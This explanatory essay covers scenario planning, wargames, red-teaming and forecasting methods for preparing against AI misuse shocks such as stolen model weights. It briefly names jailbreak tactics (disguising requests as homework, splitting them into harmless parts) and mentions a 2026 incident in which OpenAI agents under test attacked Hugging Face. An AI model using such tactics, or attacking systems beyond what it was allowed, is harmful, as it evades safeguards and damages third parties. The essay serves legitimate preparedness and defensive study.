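# Scenario planning, red-teaming and tabletop exercises for sudden AI misuse and security shocks

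## What the methods are and why the date of a shock is hard to know

Scenario planning, tabletop exercises, wargames and red-teaming are ways of preparing for a crisis. Soldiers, civil defence planners and oil companies shaped them in the twentieth century, mostly with wars and supply crises in mind. Governments and AI companies now use them to prepare for shocks from artificial intelligence. Here, a shock is a sudden and serious harm from the misuse or failure of AI, or a sudden jump in a dangerous capability, on a date that nobody could have forecast. For example, criminals might use a new model to attack a hospital network's computers, or a model working with little supervision might damage systems it should not have accessed. Some of the people who would have to respond work in government, and others work at frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models.

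In a hypothetical case, a frontier developer has trained a model that is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Someone steals a copy of the model's weights, the file of learned numbers that determines how it behaves. With the weights and enough computing hardware, the thief can run the model privately. The company can't refuse the thief's requests, watch for abuse or switch off the stolen copy.

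### Kind, likelihood and date

Before the theft, the company can ask what could happen, how likely it is, and when it would happen. It can answer the first question much better than the last.

An AI developer knows where copies of its model are stored and which employees and machines can read them. From that it can list ways the model could get out, such as a bribed engineer, a break-in through a supplier or a careless upload. Its own tests give it a rough idea of what a thief could then do with the model. But the list will have gaps. deLeon (1973) recalls in *Scenario Designs*, a report from the American research organisation RAND, that four Western governments spent three years on contingency plans for Berlin and were still unprepared when the Wall went up in 1961. President Kennedy reputedly rang one of the American planners to complain that, however many plans they wrote, none covered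 what actually happened. Planners also sometimes think of the right event and reject it. In 1961 the Pentagon's war games agency turned down proposals for games about a war between China and India and about Soviet missiles in Cuba, because it thought them too unrealistic, and both events happened in 1962.

Likelihood is harder to estimate, and it means little without a time period. A probabilistic forecast gives a numerical probability that a precisely defined event will happen by a stated date, so that somebody can score it later. An example is "a 10% chance that an outsider obtains the complete weights before the end of next year". The company would have few comparable thefts from which to derive the 10%, and two sensible people's estimates might differ by a factor of five.

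Suppose, though, that the company knew the annual chance of theft was exactly 10% until a theft happened. The chance of a theft within ten years would then be 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. That is a strong reason to prepare, but it doesn't help much in predicting the date. The most likely single year is the first, at 10%, and the chance that the theft happens in the tenth year is about 4%. An 80% interval for the date, with a 10% chance on either side, would run from the end of the first year until late in the twenty-second. Better forecasting of the annual chance would not narrow this interval much, because the spread comes from the theft having the same chance of happening each year until it occurs.

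deLeon had a version of the same point about Berlin. A crisis there in 1981 specifically was very improbable, he wrote, but it was just as improbable that twenty years would pass without one, and more dangerous to assume so.

Some future events can be dated in advance because their cause has already occurred. Pierre Wack, who directed scenario work at the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell, called these predetermined elements. *Scenarios* (Wack, 1985) gives the example of heavy monsoon rain on the upper Ganges. Anyone who knows that the rain has fallen also knows that something extraordinary will happen at Rishikesh within two days, at Allahabad three or four days after that, and at Benares two days later still. Wack's other example was a roof in the Philippines, where the weather is usually mild but typhoons are frequent enough that the builder can be sure one will eventually test the roof, without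 knowing when. The position of a company guarding valuable model weights is closer to the builder's, because it can expect an attack but can't know the date.

### What each method adds

A scenario is a concrete, plausible account of how events could unfold. The Hudson Institute's *The Use of Scenarios* describes it as a hypothetical sequence of events leading to some situation, and states that it is not a predictive device. Much of a scenario's value comes from its detail. Writing out how a theft unfolds makes an analyst decide who notices first, a question that is easy to skip when thinking about "theft" in the abstract.

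Scenario planning means building several different scenarios and choosing plans that hold up across them. Planners base these scenarios on what they know about the actors and the technology. For the stolen model, they might write one scenario in which an employee sells the weights to a criminal gang, another in which a foreign intelligence service takes them and keeps quiet, and a third in which the thief posts them on a public website. They then test the company's existing plans against each scenario. Asking a hosting firm to shut down the thief's servers might work against the gang, but it would be useless against the public posting because thousands of strangers would have copies by evening. Logging more closely who reads the file is worthwhile in all three scenarios.

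In a tabletop exercise, the people who would have to act talk their way through one such story. A facilitator presents the scenario, and the participants take assigned roles. They might include the head of security, a lawyer and perhaps a ministry official. *Exercise Descriptions*, from the US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), describes a basic form in which the scenario then stays constant while the players discuss the problems in depth. More elaborate versions add injects, which are new pieces of information introduced during the exercise. For example, the head of security learns at nine that a very large file has been copied out of the company's network, and at ten a journalist calls. The players must then work out who may withdraw the model from paying customers while the company investigates. Two executives may discover that each thought the other had that authority, a problem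 that a written scenario rarely reveals. Afterwards the organisers write an after-action report, which in FEMA's scheme records strengths, weaknesses and the corrective actions to take.

Unlike a basic tabletop, where nobody is trying to win, a wargame has opponents whose moves change the situation the others face. Definitions vary a little. UK Strategic Command's *8 facts to level up your knowledge on wargames* (2024) describes wargames as scenario-based models of warfare in which events and players' decisions affect each other. NATO's wargaming handbook requires decisions by players, friction introduced by the rules, and feedback on the results of those decisions. The analyst Peter Perla's definition, quoted in Wargame Developments' *Wargaming*, also requires players on opposing sides. Wargaming can also be used outside war. In the handbook from Germany's armed forces, the Bundeswehr, General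 Carsten Breuer recalls that the federal government's coronavirus crisis team, which he led, used the Prussian wargame method to think through the next wave of infections.

In a game about the stolen model, one team would play the thieves, another the company and a third the government. If the company cuts off staff access to find the culprit, the thieves might notice, guess that time is short, and send copies to servers in other countries, leaving the government with a diplomatic problem nobody had planned for. A control team decides whether each move is feasible and what results. In the political-military games that deLeon describes, the control team also played Nature and any country without its own team. He thought the options players came up with mattered more than how they reacted. He also warned against reading the outcome as a prediction, citing the researchers who ran RAND's games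 in the mid-1950s, who had not expected the games to test strategies or forecast events with any confidence and found that they did not.

Red-teaming means acting as an adversary to find weaknesses. In AI, the word covers two jobs that have little in common in practice. The first is attacking the model. Testers get access to it and a list of things it should not do, then try to make it do them, for example by disguising a request as homework or splitting it into harmless-looking parts. They collect examples of dangerous behaviour and the inputs that produced it. The second is attacking the organisation. Testers who have permission to break in send staff fake emails, probe the network or challenge the assumptions in a crisis plan. They either find a route to the model's weights or record where the defences stopped them.

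A company needs to test both the model, to learn how much damage a thief could do with it, and the organisation, to learn how hard the model would be to steal. A model that refuses every dangerous request may still sit on a server with a weak password. A thief who has the weights can retrain the model to stop refusing, so the company should plan for the harm the model is capable of, even if it refused dangerous requests during testing.

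### Kahn, Wack and the oil shock

The modern use of scenarios began with nuclear war. Herman Kahn, a former nuclear scientist, worked at RAND in the 1950s, when it did most of its research for the US Air Force. He wrote accounts there of how such a war could start by accident, and became known to the public with *On Thermonuclear War* in 1960. According to INFORMS's *Herman Kahn at RAND*, he had left to co-found the Hudson Institute by the time *Thinking About the Unthinkable* came out in 1962. Scenarios should "stretch the mind", in Kahn's phrase, which deLeon repeats. In 1963 he was offering $500 for a scenario that plausibly led to general war between the United States and the Soviet Union, and said he would judge the plausibility himself.

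Shell picked up the technique from him. *Ghost in a Shell* (Andersson, 2020), a history that draws on Wack's archive, describes how Wack and his colleague Ted Newland joined a 1967 Hudson Institute exercise that looked ahead to the year 2000. Shell then planned with a system that forecast six years ahead and, by Wack's account, assumed that existing trends would continue.

Shell's first scenarios, around 1971, changed nothing. They varied obvious uncertainties such as economic growth and the tax that oil-producing states would charge, and managers could not see how to use the scenarios. Wack's team then asked how much oil each producing country had and how much revenue it could usefully spend. No country had both plenty of oil and plenty of use for the revenue. Those with the largest reserves relative to their needs, above all Saudi Arabia, would do better to leave oil in the ground than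 to pump it and bank the money. Demand was rising fast, and spare production capacity was about to run out. The planners concluded that a disruption was coming whatever anyone intended.

The planners presented this to top management in September 1972, with six scenarios in two families. In one family, an oil supply disruption came in 1975, when a price agreement reached in Teheran was due for renegotiation. The planners built the other family largely to show how far-fetched the ways of avoiding the disruption were. One of these scenarios, called "three-miracles", required huge oil finds everywhere at once, producers content to drain their reserves for consumers' benefit, and no wars or accidents in a system with no spare capacity.

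The disruption came in the autumn of 1973, after the Arab oil embargo. Shell's planners had the kind of event right but the date wrong by more than a year. By the 1973 round of scenarios the team treated the disruption as certain, but Wack wrote that they did not know how soon it would come, how high prices would go or how the various players would react. Because the timing was uncertain, the planners simulated the shock before, during and after an economic downturn, and the results led Shell to prepare for a much worse slump than it would otherwise have expected. They also worked out how much Shell would regret its preparations if the disruption did not come for five years, or fifteen.

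Foresight also did not readily lead to action. After the 1972 presentations, Wack estimated that at most a third of Shell's critical decision centres were really acting on what they had heard. The planners briefed the governments of the main oil-consuming countries too, and became convinced that those governments would react only after the event.

This account comes from a participant, writing twelve years later in a management journal. Andersson says Wack's followers engaged in "mythologization" of the scenarios, and argues that Shell also used them to influence how managers, governments and the public imagined the future of oil. That is some reason to discount claims about what the scenarios did for the company. It is less reason to doubt that the planners missed the date, because Wack had little motive to invent that admission.

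### Why shocks from AI resist dating

Shell's planners had geologists' estimates of the reserves, a price agreement with an expiry date, and the knowledge that a new oil facility took about five years to bring into service. Planners for AI have less information to work from. For the stolen model, the date of the harm is the date the dangerous capability first exists, plus the time until someone hostile obtains it, plus the time until that person uses it. Each of these is uncertain for a different reason.

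Testing can show that a model has a capability, but usually only after the model has acquired it. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023), the proceedings of a workshop hosted by OpenAI and a Berkeley research group, points out that a model's capabilities are not obvious when training ends, and that new ones often come to light only through further red-teaming and safety evaluations. The record therefore shows when testers found a capability, which may be later than when it appeared. If testers find nothing in March and a working attack in September, the ability may have arrived with an update in June, or it may have been there in March but needed a request that nobody thought to try. More frequent testing would help date the update, but would do little to uncover an ability that testers don't know how to trigger. Performance and safety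 are also separate lines of research, as Shoker and colleagues note, so a model can become more capable while its safety hardly changes.

Access can then change in an afternoon. Model weights are a file, and if a developer or a thief publishes them, a capability that one organisation held becomes available to anyone with an internet connection and cannot be recalled. The hardware needed to run a large model slows some people down, so use spreads a little more slowly than possession. When a state wants more oil, others can watch it drill, but weights may spread without any visible build-up during which a planner could revise the date. A theft that the company detects is the nearest equivalent to Wack's rain on the upper Ganges, but nobody knows how long after the theft the harm would come.

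The last delay depends on when the thief chooses to act. Shell also had to anticipate other people's choices, but it knew who they were and could infer their interests from their reserves and budgets. Defenders don't know who the thief is. He may wait for a public holiday or a week when they are busy with something else, and he may hurry if he learns that software companies are about to fix the flaws he planned to use. Defenders' preparations can therefore change the date of an attack, whereas strengthening roofs in the Philippines doesn't change when a typhoon arrives. If eighteen months pass without incident after a theft, the thief may never have got the model running, or he may still be waiting.

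## Deciding how much to prepare without a date

A government that can't predict when a shock will come still has to decide how much to spend preparing for it. In their *Foreign Affairs* essay *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, Chorev and Predd (2025) argue that American leaders should plan for AI crises whether or not they expect fast progress. They note that national security leaders seldom choose what to worry about. George W. Bush meant to reduce American commitments abroad until the attacks of September 11, 2001. Barack Obama was trying to leave the Middle East when the Arab revolutions pulled him back, and Joe Biden wanted steadier relations with Moscow until Russia invaded Ukraine. Chorev and Predd think policymakers could see many of the forces behind these events but mostly failed to plan for the hardest forms they might take. They conclude that leaders should be ready to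 adapt their plans to AI events that could come this decade, and should look now for practical steps that reduce the risk.

All three examples end in a crisis. A fair test would also count the crises that governments prepared for and never had, since that preparation cost money too. Preparation can mean anything from a contact list to a second power grid, and whether the two sides in the argument about AI progress can agree on a plan depends on what it costs.

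### When preparation pays

A simple model makes this easier to see. The hazard rate, h, is the chance per unit of time that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. Suppose a shock would cause a loss L, and a standing programme that costs c a year would prevent a share r of that loss. The programme then saves h × r × L a year on average, and it pays for itself when

h × r × L > c.

Suppose a shock would cause a $10 billion loss and a programme would prevent 20% of it, saving $2 billion. If the programme costs $20 million a year, it is worth funding whenever the hazard is above 1% a year. Two forecasters who put the hazard at 2% and 15% should therefore both fund it. If a programme with the same effect costs $400 million a year, it is worth funding only when the hazard is above 20%, so neither forecaster should fund it. Their forecasts lead to different decisions only if the programme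 costs between $40 million and $300 million a year.

Chorev and Predd's argument therefore works well for cheap standing measures. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) recommends several that look cheap, including a mechanism for reviewing AI incidents afterwards and talks with other countries, including adversaries, on how to respond to incidents as they happen. But whether the shock is likely in three years or thirty matters a great deal for expensive measures, such as rebuilding the computer networks of every hospital in a country.

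The least certain number in the model may be r, because nobody has observed the same attack on the same hospitals both with and without a crisis team. If the team would prevent 2% of the loss instead of 20%, the $20 million programme is worth its cost only if the hazard is at least 10%, and the two forecasters no longer agree about it. Evidence on whether a measure works can therefore be more useful than a better forecast. The model also treats h as fixed, although preparation can change it, and counts a $10 billion loss as ten times as bad as a $1 billion loss. A government that especially wants to avoid very large losses would fund preparation at a lower hazard than the formula requires.

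A company and a government with the same forecast may reach different answers, because the company bears only part of the loss. If $500 million of the $10 billion would fall on the developer and the rest on hospitals, patients and insurers, the programme saves the developer only $100 million in a shock. The developer's break-even hazard for the $20 million programme is then 20%, against 1% for society as a whole. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) describes preparedness as a public good for this reason. Many people share the benefits, while the burden falls on whoever has to slow development, limit deployment or pay for standby capacity. Mengesha finds that frontier developers' safety policies concentrate on preventing harm and neglect how companies, cloud providers and governments would coordinate if prevention failed. Mengesha still favours prevention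 for risks to humanity's survival, and asks only where additional effort would now do the most good.

Measures that are cheap individually can also be expensive together. In August 2026, *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, offered governments a list of steps amid a dispute over whether to slow AI progress deliberately. Each item might pass the test alone, but items that address the same shock reduce the same loss. Suppose a government can choose from many $20 million measures, each of which prevents 20% of whatever loss the earlier ones left. The first saves $2 billion in a shock, the second $1.6 billion and the third $1.28 billion. The forecaster who says 2% should stop after the fourth measure and the one who says 15% should go on to the thirteenth, so the hazard rate matters again after the first four.

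### Lead time

Some capabilities take years to build, and the shock may come before they are ready. If the hazard rate is continuous and steady at 10% a year, the chance that a capability that takes two years to build comes too late is 1 − e^(−0.2), or about 18%. The chance is about 5% for a capability that takes six months and about 39% for one that takes five years.

A programme is worth less the longer it takes to build. Suppose the government pays for it from the first day until the first shock, and it provides no benefit until it is complete. The government should then pay at most h × r × L × e^(−hT) a year, where T is the building time. With a 10% hazard and the same $2 billion saving, a two-year building time lowers the limit from $200 million a year to about $164 million.

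A higher hazard rate does not always make a slow programme more attractive. Someone who expects the shock in about six months (a hazard rate of 2 a year) should pay no more than about $73 million a year for the two-year programme, because it would almost certainly not be ready in time. They should instead spend on measures that work within weeks, such as deciding who may shut a model down.

Waiting for the crisis before starting is worse still, because the capability is then never ready when the shock hits. RAND's *Planning and Preparedness* reports a common finding across research projects on advanced AI, that the tools and plans for a crisis have to exist long before it. The calculation supports this finding when a measure is slow to build and passes the cost test. If a government can do something in an afternoon, it loses little by waiting.

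### Robust decision making

The model so far needs a hazard rate, or at least a range that people will accept. Mengesha writes that planning from a forecast can fail either because the parties cannot agree on the assumptions and nothing happens, or because they agree on a forecast that turns out wrong and the plan fails with it. Robust decision making starts with the plans instead. In *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, Lempert (2025) describes its aim as improving decisions rather than predictions.

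The analysts first write down what the decision-makers want, which options they have, what is uncertain, and how these affect each other. They run each plan through hundreds or thousands of simulated futures and look for what the failures have in common. For the stolen model, they might find that the company's plan fails whenever the theft goes unnoticed for more than a week. The planners revise the plan to deal with that, check what the revision makes worse in the other futures, and run the simulations again.

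One early study used the method to compare four climate policy options in 1,611 simulated futures: carbon taxes, technology subsidies, both together and neither. All the futures reproduced the economic history of 1950 to 2000, but their projected emissions for the middle of this century differed by up to a factor of ten. Combining taxes and subsidies was the robust choice under two different rules for comparing plans, and the analysts didn't have to decide which future was most likely.

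Many of these studies compare plans by regret, which is how much worse a plan does than the best available plan would have done in the same future. Regret is useful for AI because some measures reduce one danger and increase another. The blog essay *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) describes such a tradeoff, in which fear of misuse favors restricting frontier models to governments and trusted parties, while fear of concentrated power favors wider access.

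In an invented example, a government chooses among three plans for the next ten years. It can spend nothing new, pay $20 million a year for a crisis team that prevents 20% of the loss from any shock, or spend $400 million a year to restrict the most capable models to a few approved users. In the first of three scenarios, no shock comes. In the second, criminals misuse a widely available model and cause a $10 billion loss, 80% of which the restrictions would prevent. In the third, foreign attackers use their own model and cause the same loss, but the restrictions raise it to $13 billion because hospitals can't use the best models to find and fix flaws in their software.

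A plan's regret in a scenario is its ten-year cost plus the loss that remains, minus the same total for the best plan in that scenario. Regrets are in billions of dollars.

| Plan | No shock | Criminals misuse an available model | Foreign attackers use their own model | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spend nothing new | 0 | 4.0 | 1.8 | 4.0 |
| Crisis team | 0.2 | 2.2 | 0 | 2.2 |
| Restrict access | 4.0 | 0 | 8.8 | 8.8 |

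In the second scenario, for example, the crisis team costs $0.2 billion and leaves a loss of $8 billion, while the restrictions cost $4 billion and leave a loss of $2 billion. The regret from choosing the team is therefore $2.2 billion, the difference between $8.2 billion and $6 billion.

A planner who wants to minimize the largest regret would choose the crisis team, although it is the best plan in only one scenario. This choice doesn't require probabilities, but they can show what someone would have to believe to choose differently. Even if the foreign attack were impossible, restricting access would beat the crisis team on average only if the chance of the criminal attack within ten years were above about 63%. Two people who put that chance at 10% and 50% can therefore both choose the crisis team.

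The table's weakness is that its results depend on the scenarios and numbers people chose to put in it. Simulating thousands of futures makes the results depend less on any single number, but analysts still decide which factors can vary and by how much. The calculated regret doesn't account for any danger left out of the model.

### Assumption-based planning

Planners often have a plan already and want to know where it is weak. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) sets out a method for this that RAND had developed for the US Army. The method starts from the assumptions in the existing plan. The Army had been extrapolating trends to predict the most likely future, but the collapse of the Soviet empire made that look unwise even for the short term.

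The planners first list the plan's assumptions. A company's plan for a stolen model might assume that staff would notice the copying within hours, that the firm hosting the thief's servers would cut him off when asked, and that the chief executive would be reachable. The planners then pick out the assumptions that could fail within the planning period and would force a major change of plan if they did. In a later book, also titled *Assumption-Based Planning*, Dewar calls these assumptions vulnerable and load-bearing.

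For each assumption, the planners look for signposts, which are events or thresholds showing that it is weakening. (In scenario work more generally, a signpost is an observable event that suggests which scenario is unfolding.) Good signposts are hard to find. The Army's planners considered a world in which the United Nations had replaced America as the world's policeman, but could not say how many UN interventions would prove this had happened. An opponent may also fake a signpost. For the company, a hosting firm taking nine days to answer a routine abuse complaint would be a fairly plain sign that it won't act within the hour in a crisis.

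The last two steps produce shaping actions, which try to keep the assumption true, and hedging actions, which prepare for its failure. In Dewar's example of a dinner date and an unreliable car, repairing the car is a shaping action, and asking a neighbour beforehand whether you could borrow theirs is a hedging action. The company could shape its second assumption by signing an agreement with the hosting firm. To find hedges, its planners would write a scenario in which the firm refuses to help, and ask what they would then wish they had done. They might decide to warn likely victims directly, and to collect the hospitals' emergency numbers now.

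Dewar and colleagues say that taking every action this process yields at once is not necessarily wrong but is generally impractical, and they offer a test for choosing what to do first. For each action, planners estimate how soon the underlying assumption could fail, whether they would have warning, and how long the action takes to work. If warning would come early enough to complete the action, they can wait for the warning. If no warning would come, they can wait for the failure, provided they could act quickly enough afterwards. All other actions are candidates for doing now.

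Under this test, the company could wait until a theft happens to draft its letter to customers, because a lawyer can write one overnight. It would have to negotiate its agreement with the hosting firm in advance, because the negotiation might take six months and the company would need the agreement on the first day. To apply the test, the planners have to judge warning and lead time, which they can do without naming a year.

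The method can be fairly quick to use. *A Wargame Method for Assessing Risk and Resilience of Military Command-and-Control Organizations* (Alkire, Lingel and Hanser, 2018) adapts it into a tabletop exercise in which 12 to 24 participants spend one or two days comparing ways to organise a military command. Evidence that it prevents surprises is thin. Dewar concedes that prevented surprises are difficult to measure, and offers cases from his own practice. In late 2000 he and his colleagues pointed out to a manufacturer that its plans assumed the economic boom would continue, which surprised the head of planning. The market turned before the company had fully considered a downturn. In 1987 they found that a proposed Army doctrine depended on America keeping its lead in long-range weapons, and the Army changed the doctrine to address this. America kept the lead, so the change was never tested.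 Both cases show that the method can find assumptions planners had missed, but neither shows that it helped an organisation come through a shock better.

### Adaptive pathways

Planners can also put off part of the decision. In a method called adaptive pathways, they identify the conditions under which the present measures would no longer be good enough, and use scenarios only to estimate when those conditions might arrive. They list the measures that could come next and how long each takes to build. They carry out the first steps, avoid anything that would rule out the later ones, and monitor conditions so that they can start the next measure before the current one fails.

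London's plan for tidal flooding, Thames Estuary 2100, benefits 1.42 million people and 586,000 homes, according to the Environment Agency's *Taking an adaptive approach*. Its threshold for raising the defences downstream of the Thames Barrier is a water level rather than a date. *An adaptation pathway in action* (2021) gives the level as 5.24 metres above the national reference height at Southend-on-Sea, for a tide with a one-in-a-thousand chance of occurring in any year. The plan also has deadlines, but they are estimates that are revised as measurements come in.

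In the first full revision of the plan, the Environment Agency brought forward the deadline for adapting the defences upstream of the barrier from 2065 to 2050, according to its *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023*. It also brought forward the decision on what should replace the barrier from 2050 to 2040, keeping every option open until then, but still expected the replacement itself in 2070. *Tackling tidal flood risk* (2023) explains that the sea was rising at about the rate the original plan had anticipated, but that operators were having to use the barrier more often, which suggested raising the upstream defences sooner.

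Flood planners get more warning than AI planners. The sea rises slowly enough for a review every ten years, and a decision in 2040 leaves thirty years before the new barrier is due. AI planners may learn of a dangerous ability only well after a model has it. Pathways therefore suit the parts of AI preparedness that grow gradually, such as a ministry's staff of incident specialists or the security of a developer's data centres. They give little help against a theft that comes without warning, which the developer must prepare for in advance.

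The general idea still applies to regulation. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) notes that regulators will continue to have too little information about AI. Among other things, it proposes giving policymakers the capacity and resources to act early and then scale up their response, and making regulation responsive to changing conditions. For example, a government could keep a small inspection team that it can enlarge within a month. It would pay a modest amount every year for the small team and the full cost of a large one only if needed. How well this works depends on choosing triggers (observations agreed in advance to set off a specified action) that come early enough.

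### Can any frightening story justify spending?

A critic might object that all this makes it too easy to spend money. CSIS's *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, an essay from another Washington think tank, argues that frightening stories attract larger audiences than happy ones, that companies and commentators use AI doom to win attention, and that exaggerated fear can lead to bad policy. Such stories can also skew the break-even model by inflating the imagined loss. If someone raises that loss from $10 billion to $10 trillion and leaves the share prevented at 20%, the $400 million programme breaks even at a hazard of one in 5,000 a year, which nobody can distinguish from one in 50,000.

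The regret table has the same weakness. If an official persuades planners to triple the estimated loss in the criminal scenario to $30 billion, the largest regret for the crisis team rises to $14.2 billion, while the largest regret for restricting access stays at $8.8 billion. A planner who minimizes the largest regret would then switch to restricting access, the most expensive plan, because a single estimate changed.

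Planners can ask for r as well as L. An engineered pandemic scenario may involve an enormous loss, but it supports faster agreements with hosting firms only if those agreements would prevent some of that loss. Planners can also calculate how likely a scenario must be to justify a plan. Even with the $30 billion loss, and with the foreign attack ruled out, restricting access beats the crisis team on average only if the chance of the criminal attack within ten years is above 21%. An official who wants the restrictions should be willing to defend a probability that high. Finally, planners can set a limit on regret and count the scenarios in which each plan stays within it. With a limit of $2.5 billion, the crisis team passes in all three scenarios before the official's change and in two afterwards, while restricting access passes in one both times.

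The objection is still strong against expensive measures that help in only one scenario, especially when the person describing that scenario would receive the money. It is weaker against a cheap measure that helps in many scenarios, because most of the case for the measure remains if any one scenario is rejected.

### Rare shocks and common harms

Money for rare shocks may come from work on everyday harms, such as fraud with cloned voices. A programme can pass the break-even test and still be a poor use of that money. At a 2% hazard, the $20 million crisis team saves $40 million a year on average. If an anti-fraud programme that costs the same would save $60 million, a government that can afford only one should choose the anti-fraud programme. This alternative raises the crisis team's break-even hazard from 1% to 3%, so the forecasts of 2% and 15% again fall on opposite sides of it.

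Efforts to reduce common harms are also easier to evaluate, because officials can count those harms. They will know within a year or two whether fraud has fallen, but may wait a decade to learn whether a crisis team works. This is a reason to discount the team's claimed benefits. It is also a reason to expect budgets to neglect rare shocks even when the spending would be worthwhile, because an official who cuts the team will probably see no consequences while in office.

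How much preparation is worthwhile depends heavily on whether the same people and equipment can also handle routine incidents. RAND researchers ask which "no regret" investments would benefit societies whether or not a new risk materialises. If the crisis team handles small incidents in ordinary weeks and prevents $15 million of losses a year that way, its value in a rare shock has to cover only the remaining $5 million of its yearly cost. The break-even hazard then falls to a quarter of 1%.

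A little anecdotal evidence suggests that preparing for a large crisis helps with smaller ones. *You (Yes You) Need a February 2020 Checklist for AI Policy*, a memo written in early 2026, urges people in AI policy to plan in detail for the moment when AI suddenly becomes the world's most important issue. That July, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI described the incident in a technical report in August. Some people later told the memo's author that planning based on the memo had been very helpful in their response to the attack. These reports are second-hand and come from people who liked the memo enough to use it, and they don't show how the response would have gone without it. There is not even this much evidence for a stockpile that goes unused until the shock, so the case for it depends entirely on the hazard rate and on how much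 of the loss it would prevent.

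## What forecasts and scenarios can each tell a planner

A planner deciding whether to pay for a crisis team needs to know how likely a shock is and what would happen during one. Forecasters estimate the likelihood, while scenario planners and wargamers explore what could happen. Researchers have tested parts of both approaches, mostly on politics and business disputes. Their results suggest that imagining scenarios can make people worse at estimating likelihood, while acting out a conflict can make them better at predicting what the parties will decide.

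### Why detailed stories seem more likely

The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected forecasts from political and economic experts for almost twenty years. Collins reports in *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment*, a review of the resulting book, that the experts typically had a doctorate and averaged twelve years' experience. Tetlock asked them how likely each of three outcomes was for each event, such as a government losing ground, holding its position or gaining. The experts barely did better than someone who gave every outcome a one-in-three chance. The better forecasters, whom Tetlock called foxes, combined many small pieces of knowledge and changed their minds fairly readily. Hedgehogs, who applied one big idea to everything, did worse.

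Tetlock then gave some of the experts scenario exercises about the break-up of Canada and the future of Japan's economy. On Canada, the experts first answered a simple question about whether Quebec would secede, and their probabilities added up to 100%, as they should. They then worked through a branching set of scenarios that combined separatist election victories, referendum results, economic downturns and levels of acrimony, and gave each branch a probability. These probabilities added up to 158% on average, and to 209% among the foxes.

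Dividing every figure by the total brings the sum back to 100%, but it doesn't restore the lost accuracy. Collins reports that after the foxes adjusted their figures, they were only as accurate as the hedgehogs. A 2006 post on the economics site Econlib adds that the exercises led people to raise their probabilities for events that never happened, and that foxes who specialised in the topic were the most affected. A likely reason is that specialists can most easily supply the details that make a story convincing.

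Behind this lies an error called the conjunction fallacy, which Montgomery and Nelson (2020), in *The Rise of the Futurists*, describe as judging that A and B together are more likely than A alone. That is impossible, because A happens every time A and B both happen. In symbols,

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A) ≤ P(A).

Scoblic and Tetlock's *A Better Crystal Ball* (*Foreign Affairs*, 2020) gives the example of war between the United States and China. People might think a war that starts with a clash in the Taiwan Strait is more likely than a war that starts for any reason at all.

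A planner writing about the stolen model can easily make the same mistake. The story might be that a gang bribes an engineer, the engineer copies the weights unnoticed, and the gang uses the model against hospitals. If each step has a 60% chance given the steps before it, the whole story has a chance of about 22%. Adding that the attack comes on a public holiday, again at 60%, makes the story easier to picture but lowers its chance to about 13%.

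People who judge each branch by how coherent its story is tend to overestimate every branch, and the total grows with the number of branches. An analyst might put the chance of theft within a year at 10%, then give 6% to a bribed engineer, 5% to a break-in through a supplier and 4% to a careless upload, for a total of 15% if only one of them can happen. In Tetlock's exercises, longer lists made forecasts less accurate, although the higher figure could be the better one here, because the list may have reminded her of a route she had forgotten. A company that wants both scenarios and probabilities should therefore collect the probabilities before the scenario workshop, or from people who did not attend it.

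These exercises tested only the probabilities people assigned to events. An expert who comes away overestimating the chance that Canada breaks up may still have noticed that nobody knows who would guard the border.

### The Good Judgment Project

Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers later ran the Good Judgment Project, a team of volunteers in a forecasting tournament sponsored by IARPA, which funds research for American intelligence agencies. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) covers the first two years, which included 199 questions, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office as Italy's prime minister before 1 January 2012.

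In the first year, the researchers randomly assigned volunteers to scenario training, probability training or no training. Each course took about 45 minutes. Scenario training taught people to imagine new futures, consider more possibilities and use decision trees. Probability training taught them to look up how often similar events had happened, average several estimates and watch for overconfidence. The researchers also randomly assigned volunteers to work alone, to work alone but see other people's forecasts, or to join a team.

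They measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the forecast and what happened for each possible outcome. Scores range from 0, which is perfect, to 2. If someone gives an event a 90% chance and it happens, the score is (0.9 − 1)² + (0.1 − 0)² = 0.02. If it doesn't happen, the score is 1.62.

Forecasters given probability training were more accurate than those given scenario training, who were more accurate than those given no training. The gains were modest, as these average first-year scores show (lower is better).

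| Forecasters, and when they made the forecast | No training | Scenario training | Probability training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, first week of a question | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| Alone, last week | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| In a team, first week | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| In a team, last week | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.19 |

The evidence that probability training works better than scenario training is also not very strong. Among first-year forecasters who attempted more than 30 questions, probability training improved scores by 10% and scenario training by 11%.

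The course that taught scenario thinking also warned people against predicting too much change and against giving mutually exclusive outcomes probabilities that add up to more than 100%. Tetlock's experts had made the second error in the Canada exercise, so this warning may explain why the scenario training helped despite their results. Someone who has learned to check the total can perhaps think through several futures without coming to believe in all of them.

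Selecting the best forecasters made a larger difference than either course. In the second year, Mellers and colleagues put the 60 best, whom they called superforecasters, into teams of their own. In the last week of a question, these teams' scores averaged 0.07, compared with 0.16 for ordinary teams. Scoblic and Tetlock say that by the end of the tournament the top performers' scores were 30% better than those of CIA analysts with access to classified information.

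### How far ahead forecasters can see

The questions in the first two years stayed open for an average of 102 days. According to Kokotajlo's *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (2019), the organisers also chose questions to which a reasonable answer lay between 10% and 90%. Kokotajlo concludes that political events seem somewhat predictable up to two years ahead and much harder to predict at five years or more. Scoblic and Tetlock are less optimistic, and say that even the best forecasters have a small and shrinking advantage over guessing at three to five years.

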